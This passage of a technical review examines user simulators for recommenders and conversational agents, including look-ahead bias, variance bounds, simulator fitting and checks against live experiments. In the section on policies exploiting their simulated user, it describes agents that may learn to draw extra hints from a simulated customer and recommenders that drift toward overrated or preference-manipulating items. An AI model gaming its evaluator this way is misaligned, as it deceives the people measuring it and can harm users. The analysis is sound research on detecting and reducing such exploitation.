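The same applies to tests of safety metrics. If a metric can't flag obvious manipulation when the true dynamics are available, it is unlikely to do so with a learned user model. Passing in one environment is weaker evidence than failing, because the metric might still fail in another.

### Many user models instead of one

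Researchers who don't trust any single user model can check whether a conclusion holds when the model changes. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) write simple test users to find out whether a recommender pushes people towards popular items. They don't try to make these users realistic, which they consider at least as hard as building a good recommender.

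Three of these users have no preferences. The "lazy" user always takes the top item, the "uniform" user picks at random, and the "ranked" user is more likely to pick items higher on the list. Any systematic trend in what they consume must therefore come from the recommender or the rules of the simulation. Other test users seek out popular items or avoid them, to varying degrees.

Yao and colleagues tested the three users that have no preferences on a large production recommender, starting each user from one random item. Popularity is a percentile, so an item at 80 is more popular than 80% of items.

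| | Uniform | Ranked | Lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average popularity of starting item | 49.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Average rise at the first step | 33.5 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| Average popularity at step 50 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Users whose trend then rises | 41.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |

All three immediately jump to popular items, then on average drift very slightly back. We can accept this result without knowing which of these rules real people follow, provided that real behaviour falls somewhere among them. But the three users are similar, since none of them responds to what an item is. Their agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend much on how users respond to an item's position in the list.

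Adding users with preferences gives a broader test. Those who strongly prefer popular items soon consume the most popular ones, while those who avoid them settle at middling popularity, so the high endpoint is not robust. The initial rise is more robust, because even popularity-averse users show a slight rise on average. Differences between models can also show what to investigate. Tian and Ekstrand's two preference models give different results on whether offline evaluation can recognise Oracle on Steam, which points to the correlation between tastes.

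As with Zerhoudi's survey simulators, an error that all the models share won't show up as disagreement between them. Here, every user always picks something, users' tastes never change, and the recommender never repeats an item or retrains during a run.

The ban on repeats may have caused such an error in Yao and colleagues' experiment with MovieLens films. The popularity of the chosen films jumped at first and then fell over 150 steps for almost every user without preferences. Some decline is likely if the recommender starts with popular films and can't show them again. Users who prefer popular films would use them up sooner, and the popularity of their chosen films did fall more steeply. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the ban constrains results on a small catalogue but expect its effect to be negligible on a large one. Allowing repeats would directly test whether the ban caused the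 decline, which adding more users under the same rule would not do.

Deffayet and colleagues vary more of the simulation. Their nine environments include some where users get bored and some where items influence later tastes. Testing in these environments can reveal mistakes caused by assuming fixed preferences, but all nine share one core simulator.

### A target written into the simulation

In all the tests of accuracy metrics on simulated users, the experimenters defined the target themselves. Tian and Ekstrand's target depends on which items a user likes, and Krauth and colleagues' depends on the ratings users give. The simulation can show whether nDCG predicts those ratings, so researchers can measure metric error as well as the error from missing data. Real satisfaction may differ from a simulated rating, but that concerns the simulation's realism.

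This doesn't extend to preference shifts. TopPop, for example, got better ratings largely by changing what users liked. In topics-dynamic, users' average liking for each topic began at about 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. By the end of TopPop's run, it was above 4.5 for two of the topics.

The static environment starts with the same user preferences and never changes them, so it gives a rough idea of how good such recommendations are by the users' original preferences. There, TopPop did no better than random choice. Carroll and colleagues' oracle results contain the same conflict between present and initial preferences, and access to the true dynamics doesn't settle it in either case.

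## When the simulator's error depends on the policy being tested

Model errors cancel in a comparison of two policies only if they are the same for both. That is unlikely when researchers fit the user model to histories from a logging policy and then apply it to histories that only a new policy would produce. The model is likely to be more accurate for a policy that behaves like the logging policy than for one that behaves differently.

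Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) faced this problem at YouTube Music, where they simulated new users to test different ways of asking people which artists they like. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, they write that a model fitted to the current policy's logs often can't predict how people will behave under a new one, so they collected training data under several policies. More varied logs give the model training data that covers more user histories, but they don't remove a second kind of error, which comes from the simulator's inputs. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Controllable User Simulation* that this error can be large even if the simulator fits its logs perfectly.

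### A label that gives away the ending

Tennenholtz and colleagues study simulated users for conversational agents, such as shopping assistants. The policy here is the agent's rule for choosing its replies. Evaluators often want to test an agent on a particular kind of user, so they use simulators that take a label, such as "easily frustrated", and write messages to match. Usually, a language model reads each complete logged conversation and assigns a label, and the simulator then learns to predict the user's messages from the label and the conversation so far.

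But the complete conversation includes the agent's replies. If the logging agent gave useless answers, many users got angry, and the annotator may have labelled them "easily frustrated". The simulator then learns to write angry messages for users with this label, and may keep doing so even when a new agent answers perfectly. The paper calls this *look-ahead bias*, because the label gives the simulator information about later events when it writes earlier messages.

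The paper's numerical example is a small recommender. A user makes a vague request, the agent recommends one of two items, and the user buys it or leaves. The label records whether the user bought. Item 1 leads to a purchase 80% of the time and item 0 does 20% of the time. The logging policy recommended both equally often, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase. The last row below adds a policy that always recommends item 0.

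| Policy | True success rate | Simulated success rate | Model error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always item 1 | 80% | 50% | −30 |
| Each item half the time (logging policy) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always item 0 | 20% | 50% | +30 |

The simulator labels half of its users "buys", as in the logs. Everyone with that label in the logs bought something, so a simulated user with the label buys whichever item appears. The best and worst policies therefore tie in the simulator, although their true success rates differ by 60 points.

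The simulator's overall success rate on the logging policy is correct, so checking that rate would not reveal the problem. Checking which item each purchase followed would reveal it, because 80% of purchases followed item 1 in the logs but only half do in the simulation.

All of the error in this example comes from the mix of labels. If the evaluator gave the "buys" label to 80% of users, the simulator would give the correct result for the policy that always recommends item 1, but the simulation was supposed to estimate that 80%.

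### The first theorem: bias

Theorem 1 gives the size of the distortion for any conversation τ. Write h_t for the conversation up to and including the user's message at turn t, a_t for the agent's reply, z for the label, and P_b for probabilities in the logged data. Then

P_sim(τ) / P_true(τ) = average over z of ∏_t [P_b(z | h_t) / P_b(z | h_t, a_t)]

where the average is over the labels that the annotator might give to τ. The left side compares how often the conversation occurs in simulation and in reality under the same policy. On the right, each factor compares the probability of the label just before the agent's reply with its probability just after. If no reply ever changes the probability of the label, every factor is 1 and the simulation is correct.

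In the example, the probability of a purchase is 0.5 before the recommendation and 0.8 after item 1 is recommended, so purchases of item 1 are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as common in the simulation as they should be. Purchases of item 0 are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as common as they should be.

The right side does not contain the new policy, so the distortion of a given conversation depends only on the logging policy. But the new policy affects which conversations take place, so the error in the average score still depends on the new policy. For example, a policy that always recommends item 1 produces only conversations in which the simulator underestimates purchases.

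### The second theorem: variance

The second theorem covers an evaluator who fixes the label and then changes the policy. In the paper's worked case, users open with request A or request B equally often. Under the logging policy, conversations that open with A always succeed, and those that open with B succeed half the time. A stricter new policy lowers these rates to 50% and 10%. Request A opened 2/3 of the successful conversations in the logs but would open 5/6 of the successful conversations under the new policy. A simulator conditioned on the success label still opens with A 2/3 of the time.

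One could correct for this by weighting each simulated conversation by the true probability of the user's messages under the new policy divided by their simulated probability. Here the weight is 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B. The weights average 1, and their variance is 0.125. With a perfect simulator, every weight would be 1 and the variance 0.

Over a longer conversation, the weights from each turn multiply. Their average stays at 1, but their mean square grows at each turn by a factor of 1 plus that turn's variance. If every turn's variance is at least η, the variance of the final weight after T turns is at least

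(1 + η)^T − 1.

For η = 0.1, this is about 1.6 after 10 turns and about 116 after 50. By a common rule of thumb for weighted samples, 1,000 simulated conversations would be equivalent to at most about 385 unweighted ones at 10 turns and about 9 at 50. An evaluator who does not use the weights avoids this variance, but the simulated conversations may not represent real ones.

The bound requires the variance to be at least η at *every* turn, for every history that the simulation can reach. What each user message implies about the label must therefore keep differing between the old and new policies. Tennenholtz and colleagues' own examples show that testing a new policy doesn't guarantee this, though they claim it does. In the example with requests A and B, the user's second message is the outcome itself, which the label determines under both policies. That turn adds no variance, so the total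 stays at 0.125 instead of rising to the 0.27 that the formula gives for two turns. In the recommender example, the weights don't vary at all, yet the success rate is wrong by 30 points. A simulator can have either bias or variance without the other.

### Three remedies

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three changes to how the simulator learns:

- **Use only traits fixed before the conversation**, such as demographics or the user's initial goal. The agent's replies can't affect these, so every factor in Theorem 1 is 1.
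- **Update the user's state at each turn.** An annotator labels the user's mood and intent from the conversation up to that point, and the simulator learns to generate this state before writing each message.
- **Tell the simulator which policy it is facing**, for example by including the agent's instructions in its input. This lets the simulator adjust what a label means for each agent, but for an unseen agent it relies on the network to generalise.

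The first two can be combined. An evaluator sets a starting mood and a rule for how the user reacts, such as losing patience quickly when the agent misunderstands, and the simulation determines whether the user ends up frustrated. By Theorem 3, this arrangement has no look-ahead bias, and all its weights equal 1 under any new policy. The proof assumes that the simulator has learned the users' behaviour perfectly, so it doesn't rule out errors on unfamiliar histories.

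### Tests on two sets of conversations

The first experiment tests for look-ahead bias without changing the policy. It uses WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The simulators are fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and they exchange messages with another model trained to imitate the logged assistant. The table compares real users with three of the simulators. The whole-conversation label summarizes how the exchange went.

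| | Real users | No label | Whole-conversation label | State updated each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.31 | 3.55 | 7.37 | 4.78 |
| Words per turn | 113.3 | 85.6 | 81.4 | 109.5 |
| Conversations with iterative refinement | 48.4% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 30.2% |
| Conversations with highly detailed requests | 11.5% | 11.3% | 24.5% | 21.1% |
| Task left unresolved | 85.4% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 76.8% |

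The whole-conversation label makes conversations much too long. According to the paper, this is because the simulator keeps talking until everything in the label has happened. Updating the state at each turn largely corrects the length, and a repeat with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B gave similar results. The paper's figures don't support its claim that this remedy also resolves the distortions in content. Highly detailed requests are still nearly twice as common as among real users, and the share of unresolved tasks is further from the true value than with the whole-conversation label.

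The second experiment changes the policy. Paid participants shopped for footwear with 13 assistants, each with its own personality. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained the simulators on conversations with nine of the assistants and tested them on conversations with the other four. The next table shows how many words users wrote per turn.

| Unseen assistant | Real users | Whole-conversation label | State updated each turn | Updated state plus assistant's instructions |
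|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Expert (dry, technical) | 12.0 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Empathetic Listener | 11.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| Efficient Matchmaker (very terse) | 11.7 | 25.4 | 14.1 | 11.8 |
| Enthusiastic Rambler | 12.4 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.5 |

Real users wrote about the same amount to all four assistants. The simulator with a whole-conversation label underestimates that amount for two assistants and overestimates it for the other two, so the errors add up when an assistant from the first pair is compared with one from the second. For the Expert and the Matchmaker, a real difference of 0.3 words becomes a simulated difference of 16.6 words in the opposite direction. The simulator with both remedies is within 0.2 words of the real value each time.

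The evidence for growing variance is weaker. The paper compares the variance in total word count among simulated users with that among real users. With the whole-conversation label, the simulated variance was 1.76 times the real variance in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in those with six or more turns. With both remedies, the ratio stayed close to 1. But the 95% confidence interval for the 7.19 ratio is 1.18 to 16.27, and word count is only a proxy for the weights in the theorem.

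A more direct test estimated the weights using two classifiers, one trained on logs from the familiar assistants and one on logs from the unseen ones. Between two and five turns, the variance of the weights rose from 0.24 to 5.14 with the whole-conversation label, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 with both remedies. The theory predicts this pattern, but the two sets of variances are not directly comparable, because the first set of weights refers to the final label and the second to the turn-by-turn states. Classifier errors also multiply from turn to turn, which could explain some of the growth.

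A third test measures how well each assistant keeps users from getting frustrated, which is closest to what an evaluator would want to know. Among real users, between 8.1% and 13.4% expressed frustration, depending on the assistant. When the simulated user's label included "ends frustrated", the rate was between 75% and 78% for all four assistants, and the Empathetic Listener, which did best with real users, did worst. When a reaction rule for impatient users replaced this label, the rate ranged from 9.8% for the Listener to 38.6% for the Domain Expert, and the assistants ranked in the same order as with real users. No real users were known to be impatient, so there is no way to check whether 38.6% is accurate.

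### What happens without a label

Look-ahead bias comes only from labels that encode later events. A simulator with no label avoids it, as Tennenholtz and colleagues note, but the evaluator then can't choose what kind of user to simulate. The simulator also still has to predict histories that are rare or missing in its log. The published results for the four unseen assistants don't include a simulator without labels, so they don't show how much error comes from predicting those histories alone.

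The simulator that updates the user's state at each turn has no look-ahead bias by design, yet it overestimates words per turn by 2.4 with the terse Matchmaker. Adding the assistant's instructions nearly eliminates this error, even though real users never saw them. The paper assumes that users respond only to the conversation so far, so the instructions presumably help the network generalise to an unfamiliar assistant.

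The 2022 experiment shows the same kind of error. The network that forecasts users' current preferences uses only past slates and choices, so it can't have look-ahead bias, but it underestimated one policy's engagement by a quarter.

A label can also be only partly contaminated. Hsu and colleagues infer each user's musical tastes from the artists the user played most in the weeks after signing up, and use these tastes to model how the user answered the sign-up questions. But what people played depended partly on early recommendations, which depended partly on those answers. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and expect the effect to shrink over a longer period, as people search and explore for themselves.

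### Is the 2022 counterfactual model exposed?

The network that Carroll and colleagues use to estimate natural preferences may have a similar problem. The initial preference it receives is estimated from the same history that it learns to reconstruct, so its input contains information about the choices it has to predict. Neither paper makes this connection, which is an inference from the published algorithms.

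In an invented example, half of users are type 1 and have an 80% chance of picking item 1, and the rest are type 0 and have a 20% chance. After a user picks item 1 once, the correct belief is 80% that the user is type 1. Suppose a network is then trained to predict that same choice from that belief. In the training data, a belief of 80% always goes with a choice of item 1, so the network does best by treating the user as certainly type 1. Because it has counted one choice twice, it would predict an 80% chance that the user picks item 1 from a fresh slate, when the correct figure is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

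The real case is milder in at least two ways. The estimate draws on ten choices, so it carries less information about any one of them. Also, a user's true initial preference is a trait fixed before the first slate, as the first remedy requires. Giving the network the true value would cause no look-ahead bias, but the estimate also reflects the later slates and the noise in the user's choices. Exact inference avoids this problem by applying the true dynamics to each possible starting state, without learning to reconstruct the log.

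For random slates, Carroll and colleagues forecast natural preferences without simulating any choices, which prevents errors from building up through a chain of simulated choices as they do in the second theorem. The forecast still uses the initial estimate, which becomes the network's only information about the individual user, so the network may rely on it more heavily.

Using the network to train a policy creates a further mismatch. During policy training, the algorithm re-estimates the initial preference at each step from the history so far. Early in a history, the network therefore receives estimates based on one or two choices, although it was trained on estimates based on ten.

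If the bias is substantial, it could help explain why the learned model scored both unpenalised policies more than 3 points too high on natural preferences. When a policy pushes users towards 270 degrees and the initial estimate partly reflects where they ended up, the forecast of their natural preferences will be too close to the items the policy promotes. But a vague forecast or ordinary errors on unfamiliar histories could produce the same result, and Carroll and colleagues did not measure these effects separately.

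The experimenters could test directly whether the leak in training contributes to the 3-point errors, because they know every simulated user's true initial preference. They could train a second network on the true values, give it the same estimates as the original when scoring the policies, and compare the errors. If the errors shrank, the leak would be at least partly responsible. On a real platform, where nobody knows the true values, researchers could estimate the initial preference from one part of each history and train the network to predict only the choices in the rest.

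## When a policy learns to exploit its simulated user

The shopping assistants that Tennenholtz and colleagues tested had fixed personalities and were not trained in the simulator that scored them, so model error could raise or lower their scores. A policy that trains in the simulator can learn to exploit it, because training tends to select behaviour that the simulator scores too highly.

### Why the chosen policy is overrated

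As before, a policy's simulated score L is its true score T plus the model error m. Suppose training finds the policy s with the highest simulated score of all, while policy b would be the best with the true users. Then L(s) is at least L(b), and rearranging gives

m(s) − m(b) ≥ T(b) − T(s).

The right side is the real loss from training in simulation. The simulator must overrate s relative to b by at least that much, but it need not overrate s in absolute terms, as the swapped rankings in the 2022 experiment showed. The model error has no such lower bound when the simulator is used to score a fixed policy.

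The size of the effect depends on how widely training searches. Suppose the candidate policies' true scores and the simulator's errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average result when a designer picks the candidate with the highest simulated score.

| Candidates | Simulated score of chosen policy | Its true score | Its model error | True score of the best candidate |
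|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The simulator is right on average across the candidates, but half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. Searching more candidates still helps here, because true scores vary as much as the errors do. Once training has exhausted the real improvements, it can raise the simulated score further only by reducing real performance. The simulated score keeps rising past that point, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

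Besides picking lucky errors, a learner can steer towards situations that the simulator gets wrong, because its actions affect which situations come up. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

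### One agent, two simulated customers

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem in customer-service agents, which talk to a customer and edit a database. A language model plays the customer, following a written description of what the customer wants. The agent's success depends on whether the final database exactly matches a target, apart from technical details such as timestamps, and not on the customer's opinion.

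The simulated customer can still affect the result through what it writes. Zeng and colleagues suspected that an agent could learn phrasings that draw out extra hints or more favourable replies. To test this, they trained agents based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They varied the customer's *temperature*, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At 0.1 the customer nearly always uses its most likely phrasing, and at 1.0 its replies vary much more.

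The agent trained with the predictable, low-temperature customer earned higher training rewards and reached them sooner. Zeng and colleagues then scored both agents on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of retail, airline and telecoms tasks, using two models to simulate the customer. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the low-temperature agent's scores stayed high throughout training. With GPT-4.1, which was not used in its training, the agent's scores rose and then fell, dropping sharply on the retail tasks after a peak around training steps 600 to 700. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.0 held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually scored higher than the low-temperature agent.

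Zeng and colleagues read the higher training rewards as a sign of exploitation, but a predictable customer may just be easier to learn from. The fall with GPT-4.1 is better evidence, though it has two possible explanations. The agent may have learned to extract hints from DeepSeek-V3.2, or it may have adapted so closely to one customer's phrasing that it misinterpreted anyone else's. Checking whether the customer revealed more in later conversations than its instructions called for could distinguish the two.

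The paper does not report this check for its main result. The 32-billion-parameter agent completes 79.5% of the benchmark's tasks, up from 40.7% for Qwen3-32B before training, but both figures come from tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. Training used a temperature of 1.0, the setting that still performed well with GPT-4.1, so the improvement may well be real. Comparisons with other systems are harder to interpret because many of their scores come from tests with GPT-4.1, so both the agent and the simulator differ.

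### What a second simulator can miss

GPT-4.1 is an independent check on DeepSeek-V3.2, but it is not an oracle. It has errors of its own and probably shares some of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Both are language models trained to be helpful, and both play the customer from the same kind of written description. They may explain themselves more clearly than real customers do, answer every question, and stay patient longer. An agent that asks ten questions in a row could do well with either model and still drive real customers away.

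Comparing two simulators understates the selection effect when they share errors. In the bell-curve example, if the simulators' errors are the same size and have a correlation of ρ, the second overrates the chosen policy by ρ times as much as the first. Zerhoudi's survey simulators had 0.58 of their error variance in common. With a correlation of 0.58, the first simulator would overrate the policy chosen from 100 candidates by 1.77 and the second by 1.03, so the drop between them would show only 0.74 of the 1.77.

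A developer could use the second simulator to decide when to stop training, for example at the peak around step 650. But its score at the peak would then tend to be too high, because that score was used to select the policy. Avoiding this bias would require a third simulator that was not used for training or stopping, and even that would not remove errors common to all three.

### Fitting the simulator against its exploiters

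Raising the temperature makes a simulator less predictable without correcting its mistakes. If a simulated reader likes sensational stories too much on average, making each choice noisier won't necessarily fix the average. Dann and colleagues instead change how the simulator learns. Fitting a simulator usually means making its predictions accurate on average over the data. They propose choosing the simulator M̂ that solves

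min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

where M is the real environment and V_π is the total discounted reward that policy π earns. The quantity between the bars is the size of the model error for that policy. The formula describes a game in which one player looks for the policy with the largest model error and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce it.

If the largest error is ε, the inequality from the start of this section implies that a policy with the highest possible simulated score has a real score at most 2ε below the best possible. It also implies that any two policies whose simulated scores differ by more than 2ε are ranked correctly by those scores.

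Solving this game directly would mean searching over all policies and measuring how each performs in reality. Dann and colleagues replace the policy player with a *critic*, a network that compares real outcomes with simulated ones after the same action in the same situation. The simulator learns to make the two indistinguishable to the critic. For continuous states, the guarantee is

largest model error ≤ γ · L_v · κ · (ε_model + ε_critic).

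The discount factor is γ, and L_v limits how sharply expected future reward can change between similar states. The term ε_model is the average mismatch that the critic still detects, and ε_critic allows for mismatch that the critic is too limited to detect. The last factor, κ, measures how well the data cover the policies. For each state-action pair, a policy's discounted visit count must be at most κ times that pair's share of the data.

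Coverage is the weak point of the guarantee. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so when γ is 0.99, κ is at least 100 even with ideal data. If a policy can reach situations that never appear in the data, there is no guarantee.

To improve coverage, Dann and colleagues train another policy in the real environment and reward it for the simulator's error at each step. This policy learns to reach the situations that the simulator predicts worst, which provides new training data for the simulator. They prove that the largest model error in the original game is at most γL_v times the highest total error such a policy can collect.

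Dann and colleagues call this result a duality, but the bound holds in only one direction. A policy can collect many prediction errors that have no effect on its reward, such as errors about static on a background television. Matching that static is part of the critic's objective but not of the original one. They acknowledge that the critic no longer focuses on exploitable errors and can be overly conservative.

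### Tests on control tasks

The experiments use physics tasks, where the researchers can run the true dynamics. In five of them, the initial data under-represented situations where the dynamics change sharply, such as a foot hitting the ground. The new method reduced the prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit. The average error over all situations fell in four tasks but rose from 0.055 to 0.076 in the fifth, a pendulum. The ordinary fit used only the initial data, while the new method collected more data where its errors were large, so the extra data may explain much of the gain.

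In another experiment, the researchers gave each method a million steps in the true environment to build its simulator. They then trained a new policy entirely in that simulator and ran it in the true environment as an oracle evaluation. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return in all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's simulators failed to achieve meaningful performance in three.

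The averages are much stronger evidence than the prediction errors, because they cover five independent runs and both methods had the same budget. They still don't show which part of the method matters, because the baseline differed in both how it collected data (with a reward-seeking policy) and how it fitted its simulator (by maximum likelihood). Testing each way of collecting data with each way of fitting would separate their effects.

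### What carries over to recommenders

The selection effect applies to any policy trained in an imperfect simulator. The role of wording in *LOGIGEN* is specific to conversation, since a recommender that only shows slates cannot get hints from a user by rephrasing a question. But it can exploit its simulator more directly. The customer-service agent has to get the database right whatever the customer writes, whereas for many recommenders the simulated user's response is the reward. If the simulator overestimates how much users like an item, showing that item immediately increases the reward.

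The minimax objective also makes sense for recommenders, but the method of solving it faces three obstacles:

- **The error-seeking policy would need real users.** It would show people the sequences of items whose effects the platform understands least. In the 2022 experiment, these might include the sustained pushes towards 270 degrees that the log mostly lacked. A platform would then be manipulating some of its users to learn how manipulation works.
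- **Preferences are hidden.** The theory assumes that the state is visible, as the position of a robot's leg is. A platform sees only a user's history and would have to treat the whole history as the state. Ten-step histories with every slate near 270 degrees were so rare in the 2022 log that κ would exceed ten million for a policy that always showed such slates.
- **The critic can compare only what the platform observes.** It cannot separate user models that predict the same choices from different preferences, although they could give very different safe-shift scores.

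None of these obstacles applies when researchers build the simulated users themselves. Carroll and colleagues could have trained a policy to maximise the gap between its estimated and oracle scores on the safe-shift metrics, and reported the largest gap it reached. That gap would measure how far a policy can exploit the learned model, which their four policies show only indirectly.

### Recommenders trained in one model and scored elsewhere

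*DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train a recommender on logged data. A model predicts every user's reaction to every item, and the policy then trains on those predictions as a fixed look-up table. The policy learns to favour items that the table overrates, which often disappoint users in testing, and to neglect items that the table underrates.

A common remedy is to subtract an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward r̂, giving r̂ − λP, where P measures the model's uncertainty, often using an ensemble of models, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages the policy from relying on uncertain predictions, but it doesn't help when a prediction is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low. Zhang and colleagues also revise the predictions during training, using the estimated reactions of similar users, and report better results than with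 a fixed table of predictions.

Training in a flawed model can still be worthwhile. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) finds that recommenders trained in a learned model earn notably more total reward on three datasets than those trained without one.

An older remedy is to train in many simulators at once. In *Sim2Rec*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) train a policy to infer from a user's behaviour which simulator in a set the user most resembles, and to act accordingly. They tested it in synthetic environments and on the ride-hailing platform DidiChuxing, and report significant improvements. The argument for the method depends on at least one simulator being close to the real user, which may not be true if all of them were trained on the same narrow log.

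Some recent experiments use one model for training and another for scoring, as Zeng and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) trains a video recommender on feedback from an ensemble of five neural networks and scores it with a model based on matrix factorisation. The paper calls the scores surrogates for user feedback. If both models learned from the same clicks, they can share any bias in those clicks, even though they differ in form. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) trains a policy on preferences generated by a language model, then runs it in environments built from recommendation data. It warns that the policy may get worse at first, because generated preferences differ from real behaviour.

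Recorded human judgements provide a more reliable check. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* tests whether its simulator-trained policy can pick the item a user really preferred from a list of candidates. *SimRec* uses labelled target items in training too, so a wrong recommendation doesn't count as a hit even if an overly lenient simulated user accepts it.

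*SimRec* also includes a version in which the recommender plays its own user, and training adjusts both roles to make recommendations succeed. This could produce a simulated user who is easier to serve but less realistic. On complex Amazon shopping requests, this version had an nDCG of 19.77%, compared with 24.72% when a separate language model played the user and 22.94% for the recommender before training. According to the paper, the two set-ups differ in several ways, so the low score can't be attributed to any one difference.

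KuaiRec's viewing records are nearly complete, so researchers can look up a user's reaction to almost any recommendation instead of predicting it. But each reaction depends on the history the user actually had, so even a complete record is limited as a test of exploitation. If a policy would have changed what the user likes by the tenth video, the recorded reaction to that video will not reflect that change.

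## Checking user simulators against real people

Unlike a record of past reactions, a live experiment shows how people respond to a new policy. Real people can therefore replace the oracle, but only to check a simulator's predictions of behaviour.

### New listeners on YouTube Music

Hsu and colleagues ran live experiments to check their simulator of new YouTube Music users. At sign-up, the app shows a scrolling list of artists. The user selects the ones they like and can press "Done" at any point. The policy decides which artists appear next based on what the user has selected and skipped.

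The simulator consists of two recurrent neural networks. One creates a listener by drawing a location and device from the real mix of users, then generating a list of favourite artists one by one. It learned to do this from real users' later listening. The other simulates the sign-up session by estimating, for each artist shown, how likely the listener is to select the artist and how likely they are to continue.

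Hsu and colleagues kept the model tractable by assuming that users look at artists one at a time and never change their minds. The simulated users signed up through test accounts on the production system, so they saw the real software's output.

The main test used a new policy that favours artists the user is likely to select, and a simulator trained only on sessions under the older policy. The table gives the change from the older policy, with 95% confidence intervals.

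| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

On both measures, the simulation came closer to the result after launch than the live experiment did. The launch figures compare users before and after the change, so they measure its effect only if nothing else altered people's behaviour in the meantime.

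The simulation's narrower intervals are also weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. Simulating more users reduces sampling noise, but as Hsu and colleagues point out, it doesn't make the model itself any less likely to be wrong.

They then used the simulator to adjust how much weight a policy gives to covering a wide range of music. Of nine alternative settings, a weight of 0.2 did best in simulation, with 2.35% more artists selected than under the existing setting. In a large live experiment, the gain was 0.79%. Some overestimation is expected because this setting was chosen for having the best simulated result of the nine.

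The live experiment also tested settings of 0.05 and 0.001, and the simulator put all three settings in the right order for artists selected. When Hsu and colleagues split the experiment into three shorter periods, each gave a different order, and only one matched the full result. They suggest that a large simulation may rank policies better than a small live test. However, the three results in the full experiment differed by less than 1 percentage point, with margins of error between 1.2 and 2.0 points, and a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

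The simulator ranked the settings incorrectly by number of artists shown. The published table lists the 0.2 setting last in the live experiment, although its own figures put it first, but the simulator's order matches neither ranking.

Hsu and colleagues say the method worked partly because the policies they tested were not radically different from those in the logs. They don't claim that it would work for every new policy.

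### When is it safer to overrate a policy?

Hsu and colleagues suggest that overestimating a policy may do less damage in the long run than underestimating it. An overestimated policy goes on to a live test, which reveals its true value and supplies data for correcting the simulator. If the simulator underestimates a good policy, the platform discards it and never learns that it was good.

As a rough calculation, suppose a live test exposes *n* users to a bad policy that harms each of them by *h*, while discarding a good policy would deprive *N* users of a benefit *g* each. Overrating is the less harmful error if *nh* is less than *Ng*. If 1% of users take part in the test, overrating is worse only if the bad policy harms each of them by more than 100 times the benefit each user would get from the good one.

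That margin is comfortable for choosing artists at sign-up, though Hsu and colleagues note that people sign up only once, so there is no chance to recover from a bad experience.

The argument is much weaker for policies that might manipulate people, because it assumes that the live test will detect the harm. In the 2022 experiment, the unpenalised long-horizon policy had higher true engagement than the myopic one. A live test would have measured engagement correctly for both, and the platform would have launched the more manipulative policy to everyone. The total harm would then have been *Nh* instead of *nh*, and the factor of 100 would have disappeared.

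The harm may also outlast the test, because a company can't undo a change in someone's political views the way it can withdraw a bad sign-up screen.

The other half of the argument still applies. If a simulator wrongly rates a harmless policy as manipulative, nobody will discover the mistake unless someone tests policies that look bad in simulation. Hsu and colleagues recommend doing this at a rate that depends on how uncertain the simulator's estimates are. That seems reasonable when the uncertainty is about clicks, but greater uncertainty about whether a policy will harm people is a reason for more caution.

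### Fifty-five past experiments on a food platform

Researchers can check a simulator against old A/B tests without exposing anyone to a new policy. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to act as a customer. The model first learned to predict which page follows each action. It then compared real people's actions with its own alternatives and learned from explanations of why the real ones suited the person better.

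The same team's *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) introduced ContextSim, which also gives each simulated customer a daily schedule. The schedule sets when, where and why the customer looks for something, and on what budget.

Both simulators appear to have been tested on the same 55 past experiments from a large food recommendation platform. For each recommendation strategy in each experiment, the researchers simulated the average number of pages that users visited. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, between the simulated and real outcomes. In the papers' charts of these correlations, ContextSim scores highest in its own comparison and an extended version of AlignUSER scores highest in the other. Both have a statistically significant lead over older simulators.

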